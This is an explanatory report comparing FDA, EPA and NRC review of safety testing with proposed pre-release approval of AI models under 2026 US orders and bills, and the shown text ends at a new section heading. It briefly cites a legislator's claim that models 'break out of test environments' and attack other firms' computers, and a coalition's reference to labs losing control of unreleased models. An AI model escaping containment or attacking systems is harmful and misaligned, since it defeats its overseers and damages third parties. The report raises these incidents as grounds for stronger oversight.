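# How the FDA, EPA and NRC judge safety testing, and whether AI evaluations could be judged the same way

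## What it means for an agency to judge whether safety testing is adequate

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new pesticide, and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate a nuclear power reactor. The company asking for permission, called the applicant, tests its own product and gives the agency the results. Agency staff want to know whether the applicant reported its tests truthfully. They also want to know whether the tests were good enough to support a decision, since even truthfully reported tests may not be.

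For the most part, AI developers are judged only on whether they report their safety testing truthfully. They test their models before release, publish much of what they find, and risk penalties if they lie about it. In 2026, policymakers in Washington began actively debating whether a government body should also judge the tests themselves and block a model's release when the tests are inadequate.

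### A true report of a weak test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a criminal break into a company's network. Its staff write fifty break-in exercises and let the model try each one once, without the software a real intruder would use. The model fails all fifty. The developer publishes the result and discloses that the model had one attempt at each exercise and lacked those tools. The report is accurate, but readers learn little from it about the danger, because a real intruder will have the tools and will try a hundred times.

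The fifty exercises are a model evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Much of the difficulty is in finding out what a model can be made to do. When a model fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

Misstatement liability means legal penalties for false or misleading statements about tests or risks, with no judgement on whether the tests were adequate. It would apply to a developer that reported zero break-ins when its model had broken in ten times. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. The developer in the example has made no such statement. A prosecutor might have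 a case if the developer also advertised the model as harmless, but not on the basis of the report alone.

In an adequacy review, an agency judges whether an applicant's testing is sufficient to support a decision, as well as whether the applicant reported it truthfully. A reviewer would ask why the model got only one attempt and no tools, and whether fifty exercises cover the kinds of attack that matter. The reviewer could accept every number in the report as accurate and still require the developer to redo the testing.

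The FDA, the EPA and the NRC can each judge a company's safety testing inadequate and refuse to let the company proceed. An agency could in principle only publish its opinion of the testing and leave the decision to the company. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" when a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take it. Under the paper's definition, both parts are necessary. Many rules require tests or disclosure but give the regulator no veto. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government, but no release depended on those results. Many other rules keep firms out of a market without requiring any experiment.

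The veto also changes the tests companies run, well before a reviewer opens the file. A drug company expects the FDA to set a higher bar than the company would set for itself, so it runs more trials than it otherwise would and runs them the way the FDA prefers. It also has reason to keep the agency's good opinion, because it will be back with another drug in a few years and the newest drugs earn the most. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of such a regime comes from these experiments rather than from the agency's decision. Part of their argument rests on mathematical models in which the regulator sees every experiment, though they grant that real drug companies sometimes hold trial records the regulator does not see. An AI regulator could miss far more, since a developer can run an evaluation on its own servers in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing.

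### The three agencies

The three agencies deal with very different products, and their legal standards differ too, but the basic transaction is the same in each case.

| | FDA | EPA | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | New drugs | Pesticides, including weedkillers and disinfectants | Nuclear reactors |
| Who runs the tests | The drug company and the clinics and contractors it pays | The manufacturer and the laboratories it pays | The reactor designer or power company, with contractors |
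| What the applicant submits | A new drug application: human trials, animal studies, manufacturing data | A set of studies on toxicity, residues and what the chemical does in the environment | A safety analysis report and an environmental report |
| Legal standard, in a phrase | Safe, with "substantial evidence" that the drug works | No "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" | "Reasonable assurance" of adequate protection of public health and safety |
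| Usual length of review | For a new active ingredient, a goal of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, after a 60-day filing period | About two years for a new active ingredient, often longer | In the past, three years or more for a new design; a 2025 presidential order called for 18 months at most |

The FDA's review periods end on goal dates, by which the agency has committed to decide. They cover only the review, not the testing, which comes earlier and usually takes far longer.

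The sequence is clearest for drugs. A company develops a molecule, tests it on animals, and registers it with the FDA before testing it on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials test safety and benefit in patients. Carpenter and Ezell write that the FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. The company then assembles a dossier, the full body of data and argument behind its application, and the FDA uses it to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the FDA can still require further trials, change the label as reports of side effects come in, or take the drug off the market.

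In all three fields, the applicant pays for most of the testing and either runs it or hires whoever does. This is a weakness because the party producing the evidence stands to profit from a favourable result. The agencies mostly respond by scrutinising the applicant's tests, since running the trials themselves would cost a great deal and make the government the developer of every product it judges. They prescribe methods, inspect test sites and ask for the underlying data where a summary would leave out too much. NRC staff also run some calculations of their own to check an applicant's.

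The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, tests AI models itself under voluntary agreements with the developers. By early May 2026 it had carried out 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*. That is more hands-on testing than the FDA does for a typical drug, but running an evaluation does not give CAISI the power to refuse a release.

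### "Just like an FDA drug"

In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged Congress to regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs, and several licensing proposals followed. Carpenter and Ezell complained in 2024 that the debate had relied largely on vague metaphors. In the spring of 2026, the White House also compared AI regulation to drug regulation.

In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit security holes that had sat in widely used software for decades, and gave it only to a handful of partners. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the administration was studying an executive order to set up a process for future models that might create such vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying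 that developers would release these models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this is a stricter standard than the FDA's. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects when the benefit to patients justifies them, and it does not claim to have proved any drug harmless.

The White House invited AI executives to a signing of the order in late May, then cancelled the event after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. President Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the order that Trump signed on 2 June nearly identical to the May draft, except that the period of government access to a model before its release to outside partners fell from 90 days to 30.

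Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. Officials are to build a classified benchmark for those abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), officials may not read the section as giving them authority to set up any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for that language, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

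Section 3(c) of the president's order bars officials from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. Congress can still create one, and the government keeps its powers under other laws. The clause is therefore narrower than Lennett suggests in reading it as forbidding an "FDA for AI", or than NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* suggests in saying it rules the idea out. The president gave up little by signing it, since, as a commentary at Just Security argued, an order could not lawfully have set up licensing without a statute behind it. The NYU commentary is more convincing when it observes that the same section starts to build something a mandatory regime would need, namely a government measure of when a model has become dangerous.

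Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used those other powers to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the launch of its model Sol to roughly 20 government-approved partners (The Next Web, 2026). In July, a White House official still maintained that the White House does not approve AI releases, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Few outside observers accepted this. The Center for American Progress, on the left, saw an emerging system of "de facto licensing", and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) saw "a licensing system in disguise".

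Cato's complaint about the Anthropic case concerns the difference between vetoing a model and reviewing its testing. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and had received assurances that it was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, and Cato found no report of any expert-led evaluation behind them. If that account is right, the government used the power to refuse without the judgement of testing that is supposed to go with it. Approval regulation combines the two, and the power to refuse is arguably the worse one to have alone. In August the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for, but it had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when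 Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not even tell which models it covered. Developers outside the arrangement therefore had no public standard to test against.

Pressure for something firmer came from outside the administration. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards written by the government rather than the companies, and for mandatory, "substantive" independent evaluations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December Congress had three serious proposals before it, one of which, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

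### Where people disagree

Some people want an agency to judge the testing before release and have the power to block it. Others want no approval agency. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that standards should develop from practice and that licensing would end up protecting the dominant firms. A third group wants checks without approval. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described a draft bill of June 2026 that takes this approach and would rely on published safety reports, outside auditors licensed by the government, and fines. The three agencies have a record on much of what these groups disagree about. It covers the burden of proof (which side loses when the evidence does not settle the question), whether reviewers catch weak tests, whether an agency can list the tests it needs in advance, how it handles a design unlike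 any it has seen, and how many people and months the work takes. The record helps less with whether anyone can yet tell a good AI evaluation from a poor one, and with whether an agency can approve a general-purpose model, which may change after release and can be used for a very wide range of tasks that its developer mostly did not choose.

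## The case for requiring an agency's approval before release

A developer knows more about its model's risks than anyone else, but it makes most of its money from the model after release. People who want an approval agency conclude that even an honest developer should not decide whether its own testing was good enough. Jason Green-Lowe, as director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said that "private AI companies lack the right incentives to address this risk fully" and that leading developers had admitted as much. The commentator Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *RTFB*.

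Politicians who favour government control over release argue from experience. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress "leaves private technology companies to regulate themselves". Representative Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, cites more recent evidence in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complains that developers are left to set their own rules even though their models now "break out of test environments" and attack other firms' computers.

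Supporters argue that publishing test results does not fix this, because the developer still chooses the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Disclosure alone can also put a developer that tests more thoroughly at a competitive disadvantage, because it finds more dangerous behaviour and its model can then look worse than that of a rival that tested less.

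Courts can make a developer pay for harm its model has done, and in many industries the threat of damages is enough to make companies take care. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), a standard economic treatment, explains that this threat is too weak when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both conditions could hold for the worst AI harms. An epidemic started with a model's help might cost more than any developer is worth, and investigators might never trace it to the model. Even if they did, damages could not compensate the people who died.

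Shavell treats a company's superior knowledge of its own risks as a reason to prefer liability, since whoever knows most is best placed to choose the precautions. Supporters of required approval start from the same premise, but it does not by itself justify their conclusion. They also need to show that giving an agency the power to block a release would make the company disclose what it knows.

### Why a veto produces more testing

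Two economic models support that step. In Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), a firm knows more about its product than the regulator and decides whether to test it further, submit it or drop it. In Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), a company pays for research bit by bit to try to persuade an evaluator to approve. A small example with invented numbers follows the same logic.

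Suppose everyone initially thinks that a new AI model is 70 per cent likely to be safe. If the developer releases it and it is safe, the developer earns $100 million. If it is dangerous, the developer loses only $20 million, because most of the harm falls on other people. The developer therefore expects to profit from releasing the model whenever the chance that it is safe is above 20/(100 + 20), or about 17 per cent.

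The developer can run a test for $5 million. Safe models pass it nine times in ten and dangerous ones three times in ten, so each pass triples the odds that the model is safe and each failure divides them by seven. One failure would lower the probability that the model is safe from 70 per cent to 25 per cent, which is still above the 17 per cent the developer needs to release it. The developer would therefore release the model whatever the result, so the test is not worth buying. On these numbers, repeated testing would cost more than the losses it could prevent.

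An agency with a veto would count the whole harm from a dangerous model, say $1.9 billion, against a benefit of $100 million from a safe one. It would therefore approve a model only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 1,900/(100 + 1,900), or 95 per cent. Two straight passes raise that chance from 70 per cent to 87.5 and then to 95.5. The two tests cost $10 million and passing both allows the developer to earn $100 million, so it runs them. If the model fails the first test, it needs four straight passes to reach the threshold. If it fails the first two, the chance that it is safe falls below 5 per cent, and another test costs more than the developer can expect to earn. The developer then abandons a model that it would otherwise have sold, without the agency having to refuse it.

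The same arithmetic explains why companies adopt a regulator's methods. If dangerous models pass a test as easily as safe ones, passing it doesn't change the odds that a model is safe. A developer that only has to publish its results may like such a test, since its model will probably pass, but the test is no use to a developer that has to convince an agency.

A stricter approval standard does not always lead to more testing. If each test costs $15 million and the agency requires 99.9 per cent confidence that a model is safe, the developer needs six passes in a row and is better off abandoning the model at the start, even though it is probably safe. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is costly enough, society is better off leaving the decision to the company. This should worry drug regulators more than AI regulators, because an AI evaluation usually costs far less than a clinical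 trial.

When tests are cheap, however, a developer can keep repeating them and report only the passes. The example assumes that the agency sees the failures. If the agency doesn't, a developer whose dangerous model passes three times in ten can expect to collect two passes in about seven attempts. The formal argument therefore gives much less support to a veto based only on what the developer chooses to submit than to one combined with access to the developer's full testing record.

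### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Gary Marcus's first recommendation to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 was "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He also wanted an agency that could recall products already in use. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license the most capable models, but two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included an independent licensing body.

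Researchers then began to work out what such an agency would do. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, drew mainly on how the FDA regulates medical devices and software. It recommended that regulators examine the critical safety evidence directly, and that developers pay fees to fund this work and bear the burden of showing that their models are safe.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, was more guarded in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which drew lessons from the agency without treating it as a template. One lesson was that the FDA's power over drug companies comes largely from controlling their access to the market. Another was that drug companies have to show that their drugs work, while AI companies seldom have to prove that their products do what the marketing promises.

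Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is the most concrete of these designs. It covers only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval to begin a large training run and again to deploy the finished model, with monitoring afterwards. The first approval resembles the FDA's rule that a company must register a drug before testing it on people, and the reasoning is similar, since some of the danger may arise before anything is on sale. Salvador acknowledges the difficulties a regulator would face: catching developers who deploy without permission, specifying what "ready to deploy" means, getting reliable results from experiments on models, letting harmless models skip the process, and keeping the overhead down. Defining readiness and getting reliable results are the adequacy problem, and *Certified Safe* leaves them largely unsolved.

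Legislators were slower. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in 2025, for a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would bar anyone from selling an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria. The text of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is milder, since a developer would have to take part in the programme before deploying a system but would not have to pass it. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight.

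By September 2026, the mood in Congress had changed. Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws.

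### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger proposals followed in early December, though neither is law. On 2 December, two weeks after publishing an outline, Representatives Jacobs, Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. On 3 December, Schiff announced the MONITOR Act as a set of "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

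Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, as would the less prescriptive FRONTIER Act. The first two differ on who does the testing and what happens if the government does nothing.

Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing. These are private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers' safety measures. Like the FDA, the regulator would judge evidence it did not produce, but that evidence would come from a licensed third party rather than the applicant.

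The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external, against safety standards that the government sets. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy says a developer should be able to show that it has "done their homework" before a model reaches the wider public, but the bill would require much more than that. Government staff would run tests themselves, which the FDA rarely does, so judging whether the testing was adequate would partly mean judging the government's own work.

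The two also have different defaults, at least as Hashim and colleagues describe them. A licensing rule keeps a model unreleased until someone approves it, while a power to block lets a model that meets the standards go out unless the Secretary steps in. The MONITOR Act is closer to drug approval in this respect. A slow or understaffed agency would hold models back under a licensing rule and let them through under a power to block.

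The SAFE AI Act goes further on internal use than a requirement that applies only at release. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories accuse AI companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Requiring approval before release would come too late to prevent those incidents. The coalition asked for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment, but its minimum demands did not include approval before release. Support for adequacy review is therefore wider than support for licensing.

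Some provisions of the SAFE AI Act have no real counterpart in drug regulation. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its sponsors evidently see liability and prior review as complements, which fits Shavell's analysis better than choosing only one would. The bill includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models as well.

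The bill's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues welcome the bill and rank it the strongest of the three before Congress, but they call this delay its biggest problem. A new agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but developers would release several generations of models in those months.

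Supporters also disagree about whether private or government testers could be ready sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five leading laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's approach. The paper makes it while criticising a weaker framework, under which CAISI must evaluate every advanced model before release but cannot block any, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. It concludes that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

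## The case against an approval agency for AI

Licensing is meant to keep dangerous models from the public, but opponents worry that it would also keep useful ones away, and they think the FDA's history supports them. FDA officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to wait. If they approve a drug that injures people, newspapers find the victims and Congress holds hearings. If they take two years too long to approve a drug that works, some patients die who would have lived, but hardly any of their families know that the drug existed.

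*Deadly Overcaution*, a free-market attack on the FDA from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt on this pressure. Schmidt said he could not find "a single instance" of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), written in reply to Kevin Hassett's "just like an FDA drug" remark, extends the argument to AI. It calls the uncounted victims of delay an "invisible graveyard" and warns that holding up a leading AI model could do more harm than holding up a drug. Delaying a drug harms patients with one disease, but delaying a model would hold up all its uses at once, which might include reading scans, finding drugs and patching software.

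The critics themselves describe an exception, in which people did protest against delay. In October 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA, and the agency made experimental drugs somewhat easier to get. They knew what they were waiting for, as an AI developer and many of its customers would. When OpenAI limited its June 2026 launch for the government, Sam Altman publicly called it "bad news", and the administration cleared a broad launch about twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress. An AI agency would probably hear more complaints about delay than the FDA did in the 1970s, though not from patients who didn't know that a delayed model would have helped find their cure.

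### The beta-blocker delay

The 2026 essay opens with beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain did, and only for a few uses. In November 1981 it approved another, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated how many people died because of the delay. A trial published seven months before the approval implied that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year, which means roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths over those seven months. Some clinical evidence for beta blockers dated from 1974, and counting from then raises the estimate to between 45,000 and 70,000 deaths.

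More than nine-tenths of the larger figure comes from a disagreement about when the evidence became good enough, rather than from slow paperwork. Donald Kennedy, FDA commissioner in the late 1970s, defended the agency's caution by arguing that some beta blockers might cause tumours. A great many patients would take them for years, so the FDA wanted long-term animal studies first. The pharmacologist William Wardell (1979), in *Rx: More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, thought this risk was small compared with the benefit. He estimated that one beta blocker, practolol, would save at least 10,000 lives a year if doctors used it optimally. But Gieringer's table of drug accidents lists about 1,000 injury claims for practolol, some 100 of them severe. Wardell may have been right that the benefit outweighed the risk, but the FDA had reason to question the drugs' safety.

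These estimates also assume that doctors would have prescribed the drugs at once. Gieringer acknowledges that doctors could already have prescribed propranolol after heart attacks, but were reluctant to because the FDA had not approved that use. Drugs for high blood pressure were underused for more than a decade after approval.

Gieringer's broader estimate has the same weakness. It is based on the fall in deaths between 1950 and 1977 from conditions such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia, and on expert opinion about how much of that fall was due to drugs. Gieringer assumes that delaying new drugs by a year postpones all of that benefit by a year. On this basis, an 8-month delay causes 21,000 to 51,000 deaths a decade, and a 19-month delay causes 51,000 to 120,000. Most of the benefit came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short, so these figures are projections,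 not counts of people who died because of delays.

To weigh against the harm from delay, Gieringer lists three drug disasters that struck other countries in the 1960s and estimates that each might have killed or disabled up to 10,000 Americans. Their combined toll comes close to the low end of the delay estimates, although many of the casualties were disabled rather than killed.

Gieringer doubts that the FDA's testing requirements deserve the credit for protecting Americans from the sedative thalidomide. The drug caused birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide, but 13 of 22 later animal experiments did not reproduce them. A 2024 Cato Institute article also finds no reason to think the FDA would have ultimately rejected the drug. Americans were lucky that the FDA was still reviewing it when news of the birth defects arrived from Europe. An AI agency could seldom count on such a warning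 from abroad, because developers usually release a model in many countries at once.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Thalidomide led Congress to tighten drug law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective. Congress also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the 180-day limit on its reviews. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether these changes made consumers better off. The number of drugs introduced with a new active ingredient fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

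Peltzman estimated what would have happened under the old law by fitting a model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model assumes that the number of drugs companies want on the market depends on prescription sales and spending on doctors, and that each year companies close part of the gap between that number and the number they already have. Peltzman estimated that they close about two-thirds of it. The model projects about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman blamed the new law for the whole decline.

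Peltzman argued that many of the lost drugs would have been useful. If advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, he reasoned, they would have dropped many new drugs after a few years' experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 held 8.3 per cent of their markets both one year and four years after launch. He put the annual loss from missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million, and the money saved on useless ones at no more than $100 million to $150 million. With a further $50 million lost through weaker price competition, the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

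Gieringer shares Peltzman's general conclusion but reports serious criticisms of the study. The slowdown in new drugs began some months before the law took effect, and other countries had one too. Companies may also have voluntarily become more careful after thalidomide. Sales are a doubtful measure of health, since quack remedies have often sold well. A later study using only data from the 1970s still attributed a 60 per cent fall in new drugs to regulation, so regulation probably did reduce the number of new drugs, even if Peltzman overstated the effect.

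A bigger limitation for the AI debate is that Peltzman measured only the cost of adding proof of effectiveness and control over trials to the FDA's power to block unsafe drugs, which it had held since 1938. The study leaves drug safety aside. Peltzman calls its method inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, though he reports that a companion study's results for those drugs were even less favourable to the law. Most proposals for licensing AI concern unusually harmful products, so the 5 to 10 per cent "tax" is weak evidence of what a safety veto would cost.

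Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compares stricter and looser review by studying cases in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of medical device but not for others. Matthew Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* summarises the effect of moving devices out of the strictest class: the flow of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, and about 30 per cent of the increase came from new entrants. Rogers finds no increase in severe adverse events, though Fiedler describes those results as mixed and somewhat noisy. The study is good evidence for relaxing review once a type of product is familiar, but weaker evidence about the newest and least understood products, which AI licensing would cover.

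### Weighing wrong approvals against wrong refusals

An agency that never approved a bad drug would refuse or delay many good ones. In a clinical trial, the significance threshold is the chance that a useless drug passes by luck, usually set at 2.5 per cent. A looser threshold lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the threshold that would minimise the expected harm from both errors for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases. They weighted the two errors using data on the American burden of disease.

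For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best threshold was 27.9 per cent, far looser than the standard one. For prostate cancer it was stricter than the standard, at 1.2 per cent. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cited an earlier version of the paper as support for the view that the FDA is "far too conservative", but the prostate result implies that the FDA is too lenient. Like any such calculation, the paper's depends on how likely the drug seemed to work beforehand and on the harm assigned to each error. It also covers only the strength of evidence, not the months of waiting.

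The same reasoning would give different answers for different AI models. Someone with pancreatic cancer may have no other treatment, but someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the previous one, so a short delay does less harm. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a model that helps criminals attack a hospital harms people who never used it. Both points favour a strict standard for the few models that might do such damage, but the critics' point about a model's many uses favours a looser one. The drug studies cannot settle the matter, because nobody has data for AI comparable to the burden-of-disease data. They do show that an overcautious agency can cause thousands of deaths without consequences for anyone in charge.

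Drug development times are a poor guide to how long an AI review would take. The 2026 essay compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. But discovery and trials take up most of those years, and the FDA's own review usually has a goal of 10 months or less. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 in President Trump's June order a "game changer" because it let laboratories take part without delaying releases. A review that runs alongside a developer's own final testing may add little delay, if the agency has the staff to finish it. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of the FDA, finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, which supports making review faster more than it supports abolishing it.

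### Large firms and small ones

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that the leading AI companies would help write the rules and gain from raising their rivals' costs. AEI adds that Anthropic or OpenAI could absorb the cost of compliance far more easily than a start-up. The concern extends beyond free-market groups. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarizes *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few rich companies and hinder safety research. It adds that many of these concerns also apply to disclosure, registration and auditing, which the paper examined alongside licensing.

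Evidence from drug regulation solidly supports this objection. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used British trends as a control and found that FDA rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies, while the largest apparently benefited. Large companies can spread the cost of dealing with the agency over many products.

One reply is that approval can help a newcomer, because buyers who don't know a company may trust the agency. Gieringer concedes that careful review may increase confidence in a drug and widen its market. Peltzman looked for this effect after 1962 and did not find it. New drugs won a smaller share of their markets in the year after launch than they had before 1962, although their prices relative to older drugs had not risen. But the FDA was already vouching for drugs' safety before 1962, so the comparison cannot show how buyers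 would behave if no one did.

Requiring approval only above a threshold is a better answer. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal covered only efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", and the AI Now Institute collected other early proposals that included "trigger points" for deciding which software needs review. A high enough threshold would exempt nearly every start-up and university laboratory. But a company trying to join the five leading developers would still face the full cost just as it began to compete with them. Fees that rise with revenue could reduce that cost, but the newcomer would still lack the incumbents' experience with the agency.

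### What "safe" means, and who may speak

Thierer and Chilson also object that there is no scientifically correct way to rank values such as privacy, accuracy and security, which an AI system has to trade off against each other. They expect an agency covering every use of AI to end up making policy for the whole economy, with expertise in very little of it. AEI doubts that officials could certify a model as safe when its own developer cannot stop it from making things up, and thinks a certificate would give the public false confidence.

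These objections are strong against a general certificate of safety but much weaker against a narrow test, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help in attacking a power grid. An agency can answer that question without deciding how much accuracy is worth giving up for privacy. It would have to make clear that approval covered only the dangers it had tested for, and developers would be tempted to advertise it as a broader guarantee of safety.

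The constitutional objection is harder to narrow. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before anyone hears it, and American courts are especially hostile to them. The 2026 essay argues that requiring approval for "speech-generating tools" closely resembles one. A defender could answer that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a working tool rather than a message, and that reviewers would test for dangerous abilities rather than opinions, though this defense fails if reviewers start asking about a model's politics.

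Even if courts treated models as speech, some licensing might survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system but set out the safeguards such a system would need. The censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Drug law puts that burden on the applicant, so under this precedent Congress could not copy the FDA's approval process without changing it.

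### A veto as a political weapon

The Center for American Progress worries about who would hold the power. It points out that under the unpublished framework of 2026, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and leave out the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while releasing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute recalls a real scandal in drug approval, in which makers of generic drugs bribed FDA staff to delay their competitors' applications.

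The Center still wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. This is a fair reply to the objection, since the administration has already used export controls to pull models without any of those protections. A licensing statute could leave a president with less discretion than now, provided that it also closed off other ways to restrict models, such as export controls.

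Courts would help less than this suggests, because a company that depends on an agency's goodwill hesitates to sue it. Wardell describes a case from 1969, when the drug company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin prevents heart attacks. The FDA kept demanding more data and wanted to shut down clinical research on all of Squibb's drugs if the study went ahead, so Squibb dropped it. An AI developer would have a further reason not to sue, since a model that stays current for 10 to 15 months could be obsolete before a judge ruled. To be of much use, judicial review would need deadlines measured in weeks, and the agency would need to publish its criteria beforehand so that a judge could check its decisions against them.

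## The case for checking developers without approving models

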